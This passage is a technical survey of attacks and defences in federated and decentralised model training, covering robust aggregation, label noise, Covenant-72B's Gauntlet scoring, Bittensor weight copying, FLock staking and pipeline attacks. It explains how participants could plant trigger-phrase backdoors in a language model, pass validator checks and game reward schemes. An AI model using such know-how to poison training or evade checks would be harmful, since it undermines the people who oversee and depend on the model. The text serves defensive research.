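All of these results come from plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy depended mainly on the total share of bad labels, and it mattered little whether few or many clients held them. Bad labels did much less harm on the tissue images, but this doesn't hold for medical images in general. On a set of bone X-rays, the macro F1 score (which counts every class equally) fell from 84.1 to 47.0 over the same range. Amgain and colleagues report the best result each run reached. A real coordinator might do worse, since it would need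 correctly labelled test data to know when to stop.

People who label data confuse some classes far more often than others. On a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, Amgain and colleagues got 64.4% with plain averaging and 74.5% with their own method. *FedCova* (2026) reports 41.1% for plain averaging and 61.4% for the best method on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing pictures with naturally occurring label errors. FedNoRo, an older method that tries to identify clients with bad labels, reached only 36.4%, which is lower than plain averaging. With random errors, FedNoRo came within three points of the best result at every error rate in the table from Gholami and colleagues, so success against random errors is a poor guide to success against real ones.

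### Robust aggregation

The simplest robust aggregation rule is the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' proposed changes and takes the middle one.

The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With the n values in order from u₍₁₎ to u₍ₙ₎:

trimmed mean = (u₍b+1₎ + … + u₍n−b₎) / (n − 2b)

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each update a score by adding up its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

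score(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ

The server keeps only the update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out that somebody has to supply f, the maximum number of bad clients the server expects, in advance.

Centred clipping keeps every client but shortens updates that lie far from a reference point v, which is usually the result of the previous round:

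result = v + (1/n) · sum of (uᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖uᵢ − v‖)

An update closer to v than the limit τ counts in full. The rule pulls one further away back to distance τ.

Suppose five clients propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10 to one parameter. Their mean is −1.2, so a single client has reversed the direction of training. Their median is 1.0, close to what the other four proposed. Suppose instead that the fifth client proposes 3.0 and is honest but has unusual data, perhaps because it is the only children's hospital in the group. If all five clients matter equally, the right change is the mean, 1.4, but the median is still 1.0. It would be 1.0 even if the hospital had proposed 300.

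| Rule | Result with −10 | Result with an honest 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Krum, expecting one bad client | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centred clipping, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Clipping does let the hospital move the result by 0.1, but the client that sent −10 moved it just as far the other way. All four robust rules depend on how far an update is from the others, and you can't tell from distance alone whether a client is careless, unusual or hostile.

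### What robust rules cost when honest clients differ

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that these rules rely heavily on honest clients having similar data. In practice, honest clients rarely do. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) used CIFAR-10 to measure the effect, with ten clients, unevenly divided data and three attackers. The attackers made small changes designed to stay within the normal spread of updates in one attack, reversed the sign of their honest updates in another, and sent large random noise in a third.

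| Rule | Accuracy with small hidden changes | Accuracy with reversed updates | Accuracy with large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

The plain mean failed under large noise, while the median and Multi-Krum kept the model working. Both did much worse than no defence against the small changes, because they mostly discarded honest clients' updates. Multi-Krum did worst of all, even though Al-Masri set it up with the true number of attackers. The trimmed mean also failed under noise, probably because it dropped fewer than three values at each end and so left some of the attackers' values in the average.

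FedTether, Al-Masri's own rule, is designed to penalise only clear outliers. It measures each update's squared distance from the median update and scores how unusual that distance is compared with the other clients' distances. Clients with a score up to 3 keep their full weight, and above that the weight shrinks exponentially. A client has to lie at least 1.58 times as far from the median as the typical client before it loses any weight. If no client does, the rule becomes ordinary averaging.

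This protects unusual clients only when the others also vary a lot. In the five-client example, the other four are so close together that the honest client with the value 3.0 gets a score of about 269, and FedTether cuts its weight to almost zero. An attacker who knows the rule can also keep its score below 3. Al-Masri argues that such an attacker could do no more harm than an atypical honest client, but leaves adaptive or colluding attackers to future research.

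When the problem is bad labels, the plain mean may even be the best choice. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied clients that follow the protocol exactly but train on corrupted labels. Such a client can't send an arbitrary update like −10, because its update still comes from real training on real inputs. Let A be the furthest that a corrupted client's gradient can lie from the honest average, and δ the share of corrupted clients. The mean of all the gradients is then:

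(1 − δ) × honest average + δ × corrupted average

The mean differs from the honest average by at most δ × A, where δ is the fraction of clients that are corrupted. With 10% of clients corrupted and A equal to 2, the error is at most 0.2, however much the honest clients differ. The error of a robust rule grows with the differences between honest clients, as it did when the median ignored the children's hospital. Peng and colleagues prove that the mean has the smaller error bound once these differences are large enough, and their experiments support this. The proof doesn't cover clients that send invented updates, because A has no limit for them.

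The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes two studies in which the performance of centred clipping deteriorated substantially under attack when clients' data were uneven. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, attribute this to a bias. A clipped outlier still shifts the result, which is why clipping gave 0.9 in the example when the four good clients averaged 1.0. They propose a rule under which an update beyond a certain distance has no influence. That would restore the result to 1.0, but a client sending an honest 3.0 would also lose its remaining influence if it fell beyond the cutoff.

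### Separating careless, unusual and hostile clients

Any detector based on how unusual an update looks needs a cutoff. According to *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025), a low cutoff flags more honest clients, a high one misses more attackers, and the best value shifts with the data and the number of attackers. Attackers can also imitate ordinary carelessness by mislabelling classes that a tired annotator would probably confuse. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, describe an attack that finds two classes the model already represents similarly and swaps labels between them.

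In FedSIR, Gholami and colleagues look for signs of bad labels within each client's own data. A client runs its pictures through an early version of the model, which turns each picture into a list of features. For each class, the client finds the main direction in which those features point. The directions for cats and dogs are fairly different when the labels are right, but move closer together when many cats are labelled as dogs. The client reports two numbers that summarise this overlap, and the server uses them to sort clients into clean and noisy groups.

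The clean clients then share their class directions, and the noisy ones use them to correct their labels. They change a label only when two tests choose the same new class. This kept accuracy between 83% and 84% at every error rate in the earlier table. It also treats unusual clients more fairly than Krum does, since a client with an unusual mix of classes can still separate those classes well. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026) applies the idea to eye scans, with both systematic and random label errors. It averaged 86.7% across 117 test conditions, compared with 91.8% for plain averaging when every client had clean labels.

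FedSIR needs some clean clients to learn from, but the method of Amgain and colleagues works without any. Each client corrects its own model using one already trained on unlabelled pictures. The client's model must treat two pictures as similar whenever the pretrained model does, whatever their labels. When all 100 clients had bad labels, with at least half replaced at each, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41.9% to 64.9%. Both methods run on the client's computer and assume that the client cooperates. A hostile client can report the overlap figures of a clean one, or skip the correction.

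The server can instead compare clients' updates with its own, which it gets by training on a small, clean dataset. In this method, called FLTrust, the server gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own, ignores those that point the opposite way, and rescales the rest to the length of its own. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this in *Federated Art Chase* on ten clients that trained the last layer of a model for recognising sketches. Some clients planted a backdoor trigger in their own data. With plain averaging, the trigger worked on 21.9% of test pictures when 30% of the clients were malicious, and on 31.3% when half were. FLTrust, with 1,000 trusted sketches, cut these figures to 1.8% and 4.0% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

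These results are strong, but the trusted sketches came from the same public collection as the clients' own. If the trusted data left out children, a children's hospital's updates might point away from the server's and lose influence. Gathering a representative set would also mean collecting some of the data that federated learning is supposed to leave with the clients.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) has the server generate artificial examples instead of using real data. The server then measures the loss of each client's model on these examples, assuming that a malicious model will do worse. One version, SafeFL, flags every client whose loss isn't below the median, so it would flag about half the clients even if all were honest. Another version sorts clients into clusters to find outliers. Covenant-72B also scores updates by their effect on the loss, but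 uses the scores to decide which contributors to pay.

FoolsGold does the opposite and treats clients as suspect if they are too similar. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) explains that FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over time and reduces the weight of clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction, since one attacker's fake accounts usually push towards the same goal. The children's hospital would keep its full weight, but so would an attacker with only one account. Honest clients with similar data can look like fake accounts, so FoolsGold includes a correction to reduce false positives.

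### Deliberate corruption of local data

An attacker who can choose the wrong labels needs far fewer of them than a careless client makes. Lui and colleagues needed only 0.5% of the training data to plant a backdoor in a classifier of clothing pictures. If they used the standard Fashion-MNIST training set of 60,000, that is about 300 pictures, all with the trigger and the label "sneaker". Random mistakes push the model in many directions, but the model can learn the same simple rule from all 300 of these pictures, and nothing in the clean pictures contradicts it.

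The most effective defence tested was DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy. At every step it limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so no single example can have much effect on the model.

| Pictures poisoned | Attack success with no defence | Attack success with DP-SGD | Accuracy on normal pictures with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.4% | 51.3% | 84.5% |
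| 1% | 98.3% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| 2% | 97.9% | 90.4% | 84.6% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |

Without a defence, accuracy on normal pictures was between 91.2% and 91.7%. DP-SGD lowered it by seven or eight points and made training take about three times as long. It cut the attack's success roughly in half at the lowest poisoning rate, but had almost no effect at 5%. DP-SGD limits each picture's influence, which offers little protection when thousands of pictures push the model in the same direction.

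Two other defences, spectral filtering and MixUp, did worse. Spectral filtering removes groups of suspiciously similar examples. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, it discarded 1%, enough to have removed all the poison, but the trigger still worked 95.8% of the time, so most of what it removed must have been clean. MixUp blends pairs of pictures and their labels during training. Lui and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical than heavy filtering because it takes little computation and preserves accuracy, but the attack still succeeded at least 92.0% of the time.

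In a federated system, a client with a twentieth of the data could reach the 5% poisoning rate alone by poisoning all of its data. DP-SGD would also have to run on that client's computer, where the attacker could switch it off. The server could instead limit the size of each client's whole update and add noise to it, which would restrict the influence of each client rather than each picture.

A backdoor may be harder to plant when clients can change only a small part of the model. When Perifanis and Pavlidis made every client malicious, their trigger still worked only 54.7% of the time under plain averaging. Their clients trained just 1.3% of the parameters, and the frozen layers had never been trained to detect the trigger, which probably explains much of the difference from the Fashion-MNIST results. Another attack, which relabelled pictures of one class as another, worked only when the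 attackers changed most of the first class's labels. FLTrust gave no protection when every client was malicious, because the server had only malicious updates to combine.

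## Covenant-72B: scoring and paying anonymous contributors

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware could join its training run without getting approval or giving a name, whereas clients in a federated learning group usually know who the others are. The company Covenant AI organised the run to show that strangers could train a large model together. Contributors earned cryptocurrency according to how much their updates improved the model.

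The payments came from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for many kinds of AI work. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each devoted to one task and limited to 256 participants. Miners do the work and validators score it. The network pays in newly created units of its currency, TAO. Miners receive 41% of a subnet's payments, validators 41% and the subnet's owner 18%. The miners on Subnet 3, called peers in this run, trained Covenant-72B.

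### How the run worked

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of data parallelism in which each peer had at least eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. A peer trained for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then compressed the accumulated change (its pseudo-gradient) more than 146-fold by sending only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, using two bits for each. It carried most of the rest over to the next round, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

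Each peer uploaded its update to its own online storage at Cloudflare, where all the others could read it, so peers never connected to one another directly. A validator chose up to 20 updates per round, and every peer downloaded those, averaged them and applied the result to its own copy of the model. This exchange took about 70 seconds per round, so the processors spent roughly 94.5% of their time training. At that pace, the run's 6,190 rounds would take about three months.

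On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update each round, and the validator used 16.9 of these updates. Some peers were left out because the round had only 20 places, and others because they failed a check or seemed to be copying. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many fell into each group. They counted at least 70 identities over the run and treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity on Bittensor can change hands. But one owner can hold several identities, so the number of separate people or companies could be below 70.

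### Results beside centrally trained models

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compared it with K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. The LLM360 project trained K2 on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B on 2 trillion. The figures are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly without being shown any worked examples.

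| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
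| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It took the lead on MMLU only after a final phase of training on about 14 billion tokens of better data, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase it scored 62.5, below both of the other models, so its lead probably comes more from the choice of data than from the training method. Earlier models trained over the internet did much worse on MMLU, even though their organisers had approved every contributor. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, scored 32.7, and Consilience, with 40 billion, scored 24.2, which is about what guessing would achieve.

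Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model for conversation, outside the open run. The chat version solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, while K2's chat version solved 79.0% and LLaMA-2-70B's solved 52.2%. It was the best of the three at following precise instructions, but the other two are weak models by 2026 standards. In issue 449 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark suggested that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

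The results are good evidence that anonymous contributors did enough honest work to train a capable model. They can't show whether anyone seriously tried to sabotage it, and none of these tests would reveal a backdoor.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

The scoring system, Gauntlet, came from an earlier and smaller run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe in more detail. Its main test measures how much a single peer's update improves the model:

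LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ stands for the current parameters, Δ for the peer's update, D for a small sample of training text and L for the loss on that sample. β is the size of the trial step, which is smaller than the step used in training because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the peer scores 0.002. Random numbers, a reversed update or an honest update from a badly configured machine will usually raise the loss and earn a negative score.

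This test measures whether an update is useful, not whether the peer produced it. Since every update is readable by everyone, a peer could copy a good one and upload it again before the round closes. It could also register several times and submit the same update under each name. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own portion of text in every round. The validator computes the LossScore once on that text and once on random text, and keeps a running record of which was higher:

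μ_new = γ · μ_old + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text, while γ sets how slowly the record changes. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on. If an honest peer gets +1 in 80% of tests and −1 in the rest, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update comes from training on somebody else's text, so it helps about as much on the random text as on the copier's assigned text. Each test is then about equally likely to give +1 or −1, and μ stays near zero. The same happens to most of the identities that share one duplicated update, because each has different assigned text.

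The synchronisation check finds peers whose copy of the model is out of date. Each peer reports two values from every block of parameters, and the validator compares these N values with its own:

SyncScore = (1 / αN) · sum of |validator's value − peer's value|

In the earlier run, every round moved each parameter up or down by the learning rate, α. Dividing the average difference in parameters by α gives a rough count of how many rounds the peer is behind, and a peer fails if the result is above 3. The count can be too low, since a move up followed by a move down leaves no difference. Covenant-72B kept a synchronisation check but averaged updates without reducing them to equal-sized moves, so a difference in parameters would show less accurately how many rounds a peer is behind.

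The validator also checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format. Each failure of these quick checks multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce a peer's μ to 24% of its former value. A dishonest peer could report values from the correct model while training an old copy, but its update would probably score poorly on the loss test.

LossScores vary from round to round, and testing every peer each time would take too much computation. In the earlier run, the validators tested five peers per round, ranked them, and entered the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. OpenSkill rates each peer on its results against others over time, so a single lucky update can't earn a large reward or a single unlucky one ruin an honest peer's score. The peer's overall score is its rating multiplied by μ.

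The top 15 peers by overall score each supplied one fifteenth of the combined update, and the rest supplied nothing. Covenant-72B raised the limit to 20. If a leading peer becomes unreliable, its score falls and another peer takes its place. This mainly protects the run from dropouts and weak or faulty contributors.

A peer in the top group could still dominate the average by sending an enormous update. The earlier run prevented this by scaling every update to the same length before combining them. Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median length. If 19 updates have length 1 and the last has length 1,000, scaling them all to the median gives the last one a twentieth of the total influence. Many robust aggregation rules also check for updates that point in an unusual direction, but this method does not.

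### Squared rewards and Sybil identities

Gauntlet squares each peer's score, after subtracting the lowest score in the group, to decide its share of the pay:

share = (score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity over all peers

Suppose the lowest score is zero and scores grow in proportion to computing power. An owner who runs all their hardware as one peer scoring 10 gets a weight of 10² = 100. If they split it into ten identities that score 1 each, their total weight is 10 × 1² = 10. If everyone else's weights add up to 100, splitting reduces the owner's share of the pay from 50% to about 9%. The rule gives people a reason to build one strong peer instead of many weak ones.

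The example depends heavily on how much scores rise with computing power. Gauntlet's ratings come from rankings, so ten times the hardware might not produce ten times the score. If it produced about 3.2 times the score (the square root of ten), the single peer would have a weight of 10, the same as the ten separate identities combined. If the gain were smaller, splitting into ten identities would pay more.

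An owner might also use all their hardware to train one update on the text assigned to all ten identities, then upload it ten times with slight changes. Each copy would be as strong as the original and would have been trained on its identity's assigned text. If every copy scored 10, their combined weight would be 1,000. The copies could also take half of the 20 places in the average. The validator could search for similar updates, but honest peers' updates are somewhat similar too. Lidin and colleagues don't test this strategy in either paper. Covenant-72B's hardware requirement wouldn't prevent it, since the validator can't tell from an update how many machines its owner has.

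### The earlier run and its simulations

The earlier run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds and paid contributors in real tokens. Anyone could take part and change the training program as they liked. The standard program processed about 400,000 tokens of training data per round, but a single H100 graphics processor could process more in that time.

Lidin and colleagues compared the open run with a conventional one that used 15 machines at 400,000 tokens each and 120 billion tokens in all. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag. The open run's model scored 71.4% on PIQA and 59.2% on ARC-Easy, against 71.9% and 58.9% for the conventional one. The open run's loss fell faster during the first half of training, which suggests that contributors did extra work to earn more. This makes the efficiency of the two runs hard to compare, because nobody could measure how much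 text the contributors used. The estimate ranges from 100 to 200 billion tokens.

The simulations compared three peers. One followed the standard program, one trained on twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds early on, then continued from its out-of-date model. Their LossScores varied a lot between rounds, but their ratings soon separated. The peer with more data rose well above the standard one, and the delayed peer fell behind. This supports using ratings to tell strong contributors from weak ones. None of the three was trying to cheat, so the simulations did not test how Gauntlet copes with an attacker.

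### What the scoring system can miss

Lidin and colleagues admit that Gauntlet remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that its score doesn't detect. A backdoor is probably the most serious example. Suppose a peer trains honestly on its assigned text but adds some examples in which a rare phrase leads to a harmful answer. The validator's samples are unlikely to contain the phrase, so the update still lowers the loss, and lowers it most on the assigned text. The peer could pass every check and get paid for planting the backdoor. Its influence would be limited to its share of the average, but it could repeat the attack as long as it stayed in the top group.

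They also admit that a peer can do damage before its score falls. For example, a single very large update can disrupt the whole average, so they introduced scaling. They report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of bad peers without slowing honest training, but give no figures. A peer can also send a normal-sized update that points in a harmful direction. If 25 peers are active and the validator tests five at random, each peer faces the loss test about once in five rounds and has roughly a one-in-nine chance of avoiding it for ten rounds in a row. The quick checks cover the top peers every round but don't measure whether an update is harmful.

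The design also places a lot of trust in one validator. Several validators can contribute to the scores that determine pay, but in the earlier run the one with the largest stake supplied both the list of top peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers downloaded. Someone who took over this validator could fill the list with their own peers or give newcomers a corrupted model. A stake makes misbehaviour expensive for the validator's owner, but offers less protection against an attacker who has stolen the account. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could decentralise these tasks. Every update also passes through a commercial cloud service, so an outage there could halt training even if the blockchain and all the peers were working.

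### Validators that copy scores

Gauntlet is designed to stop peers from copying updates, but Bittensor's validators can also copy each other's scores. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) explains that a validator's pay depends on how closely its scores match the majority, weighted by stake. This is meant to punish validators who give unfair scores, but it also rewards those who can predict the majority's scores without testing anything.

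Suppose three validators with equal stakes give a miner 20%, 24% and 30% of their total points. The median is 24%, and the network ignores any points above it, so the third validator gets no credit for 6% of its points, which it could have given to other miners. A validator that copies others reads the published scores, calculates the median for every miner and submits it. It agrees with the consensus better than most honest validators do, without doing any testing.

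The Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, confirmed in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) that some validators copied weights without doing any evaluation and earned as much as honest ones, or more. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, new validators have a particular reason to copy, because they need good returns to persuade other TAO holders to delegate stake to them, and they need stake to earn good returns. If too many validators copy, miners' pay depends on the few that still do the testing. Bad miners can then keep earning for longer, and good newcomers take longer to gain recognition.

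Bittensor's main defence against score copying is commit-and-reveal, the method that Lui and colleagues tested on stolen adapters. Bittensor uses it to keep validators' scores encrypted for a set time, so a copier has to use old ones. If the miners' performance has changed in the meantime, the copied scores will be far from the new consensus and the copier will earn less.

Copying can still be worthwhile when it earns less than honest work. A TAO holder who delegates stake to an honest validator normally pays 18% of the return as commission and keeps 82%, so a copier that earns 90% of the honest return does better than it would by delegating. Opentensor proves that commit-and-reveal can make copying less profitable than honest testing in a single round if scores change enough and testing is cheap enough. It leaves the effect over many rounds as an open problem.

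TrustedStake, a company that helps people delegate TAO, said in August 2025 that the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators had become negligible. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* attributes this to newer versions of the protocol and the company's own methods. TrustedStake was promoting its service, and equal returns would still favour copiers because their costs are lower. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide last updated in August 2026, acknowledges that hiding scores fails when miners' rankings hardly change.

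This could be a problem for Gauntlet, because a peer with the best hardware may stay near the top for weeks and the rating system deliberately smooths out changes between rounds. Both make old scores more accurate and therefore more useful to a copier. Opentensor suggests a different defence for future work, which is to give validators occasional tests with known answers. If one task in a hundred is a test, the penalty for failing has to be about 100 times what a validator gains by skipping a task. Gauntlet could do this by submitting some deliberately bad updates and checking which validators notice.

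### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder and co-author of the 2025 Gauntlet paper, of secretly keeping control of the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claims that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away its control over its discussion channels, and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. TAO fell 15% within two hours, from $338 to $285.

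Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all their rewards. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting messages he described as honest criticism. He didn't respond to the broader claim that he controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, an early report on the dispute, noted that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations.

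Both accounts could be partly true, because a large token holder can reduce a subnet's income without special powers. Each subnet has its own token, and trading in these tokens helps determine how much TAO the network pays each subnet. Lui and colleagues explain that Bittensor proposed this system, Dynamic TAO, partly out of concern that a few leading validators could collude over payments. The system gives more people a say, but in proportion to their money. Lui and colleagues also note that Bittensor's team temporarily halted all transactions after a theft from users in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody controls the network.

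In Alliance News' *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026), Astrid, a company active in Bittensor, said that a departing subnet operator had sold a large part of its holdings. Astrid didn't name the operator, but the description and date fit Covenant AI. Dare said Covenant AI would keep working on decentralised training elsewhere. Steeves proposed that subnet owners lock up their tokens in future, so that investors could see in advance when an owner was preparing to sell.

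The dispute showed that contributors face a risk from the token's price that no scoring system can remove. Even if Gauntlet calculates a peer's share of the pay correctly, a 15% fall in the token's price cuts the value of that pay by 15%, while the peer's electricity costs stay the same. If enough contributors leave as a result, training slows or stops even though no one has attacked the model.

### Stakes in FLock

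FLock, a system for fine-tuning models jointly, requires both trainers and validators to deposit a stake. Stakes can deter cheating for profit if the system catches it often enough. Suppose a cheat gains g if undetected and loses a stake of S if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. Cheating loses money on average when:

p × S > (1 − p) × g

If a cheater has a 10% chance of being caught and could gain $100, the stake has to be more than $900 to deter them. Deterring someone who values a successful backdoor at a million dollars would take a far larger stake.

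*Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that averages validators' scores for each submission, giving more weight to validators with larger stakes. Trainers earn more for a higher rank and a larger stake. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the weighted average, which gives them a reason to copy each other's scores, as on Bittensor.

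It also means a validator with most of the stake can use the rules against honest validators. Suppose one validator holds 60% of the stake and gives a backdoored model a score of 1, while two others hold 20% each and give it 0. The weighted average is 0.6, which is 0.4 away from the dishonest score and 0.6 away from the honest ones, so the rules treat the dishonest score as the most accurate.

The formula for trainers may also encourage Sybil identities. Suppose two trainers each stake 100 tokens, and each rank earns half as much per token as the one above it. If stake counts in proportion to its size, the winner gets two thirds of the trainers' pay. If the winner then splits the stake between two identities and submits the same model under both, they take first and second place and the rival drops to third. The winner's weight is 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 = 75 and the rival's is 100 × 0.25 = 25,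 so the winner's share rises to three quarters. The winner gains without staking more, so FLock would need to detect duplicate models or set a high minimum stake for each identity.

Cheng and colleagues, some of whom work for FLock's developer, tested FLock against a backdoor attack. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B with eight clients, each representing a government agency with its own kind of data, such as law, medicine or finance. The client with legal data tried to plant a secret phrase that would trigger a malicious answer. The test lasted 200 rounds and compared FLock with three ordinary federated learning methods that had no defence.

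| | Three methods without a defence | FLock |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success | near 90% within 40 rounds | near zero for all 200 rounds |
| MMLU score | stayed around 85.8% | rose to over 86.6% |

This is a very large effect, but the MMLU figures make it hard to explain. If the backdoor barely changed the model's general performance, the validators must have recognised the bad updates some other way. Cheng and colleagues credit the stake-weighted committee but don't explain what its members tested. If the members already knew the trigger or had examples of the attack, the result may not carry over to a real network, where validators would not know what to look for.

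The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of stakes from that of validators checking updates. A comparison with the same validators but no stakes would have helped, as would one with a standard robust aggregation rule. All eight clients ran on a single computing cluster, so the test couldn't show how real owners behave when their own money is at risk. It also included only one attacker and no dishonest validators.

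Cheng and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a finished model ignore its safety training. After joint training, the success rate of one automated jailbreak fell from 38.3% to 12.1% in the best results, a reduction of more than 68%. In two of the eight results it fell only to 19.5%, a reduction of about half. This comparison didn't involve a malicious client, so it provides no further evidence that stakes keep backdoors out.

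## Pipeline-parallel training: workers that corrupt the stage they hold

Gauntlet scores a peer by applying its update to the whole model and measuring the loss. This is much harder in pipeline parallelism, where each worker holds only part of the model and mostly passes activations forward and gradients back. A malicious worker can falsify the activations or gradients it sends, or secretly change the parameters of its own layers.

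### How a false signal spreads

A false update goes through aggregation before it affects the model, so the server can compare it with the others, but a false activation goes straight into the next worker's computation. That worker runs the program correctly but gets a wrong result from the wrong input, and so does every worker after it. The last stage then computes a misleading loss, so the gradients it sends back to the earlier stages are wrong too. False gradients affect only the stages before the attacker.

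The error can also grow as it passes through later stages. If each stage magnifies it by 20%, an error that leaves the third of 16 stages is about 11 times as large by the end of the last one. An error too small to notice at first may therefore become obvious several stages later, where a monitor would flag an honest worker instead of the attacker. *SENTINEL*, a paper by researchers at Pluralis that proposes a defence, calls this the cascading effect.

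Even an honest majority in every stage gives little protection. If a quarter of the workers in each of 12 stages are malicious and every batch takes a random route, the chance that a batch passes through only honest workers is 0.75¹², or about 3%.

### Why robust aggregation doesn't work on activations

Robust aggregation compares values that ought to be similar. A pipeline with one worker per stage produces only one activation at each point, so there is nothing to compare it with, as Lu, Dai and colleagues point out in *Position* (2024). Adding more workers to each stage doesn't solve the problem, because they process different texts. The activations for a recipe and a legal contract should differ, and their median would represent neither text, so the next stage couldn't use it. A pipeline also has many more handovers to protect. With 16 stages, every batch involves 15 in the forward pass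 and 15 in the backward pass.

The workers in a stage still combine their parameter gradients, and rules such as Krum can protect that step. SENTINEL covers only the signals that pass between stages, so a complete defence would need both. When the Pluralis researchers combined SENTINEL with Krum and with Bulyan, training still converged under attack. But their attackers falsified only the signals between stages, so this test doesn't show how well the combination would stop someone who also falsified parameter gradients.

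### Checking a stage by repeating its work

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments on this kind of attack in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models split over six processors. In a set share of training steps, one middle stage either flipped the sign of every activation or replaced the gradients with random noise. The table gives the perplexity of some of the finished models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a value of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens.

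| Model and text | No attack | Signs flipped in 30% of steps | Signs flipped in 70% | Noise in 30% of steps | Noise in 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, paper abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

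Attacks in 70% of steps ruined most of the models. Attacks in 30% often appeared to improve them, probably because the models were memorising their training text and the attacks made this harder. The "no attack" figures are therefore a poor baseline for judging small effects, although the large effects are clear.

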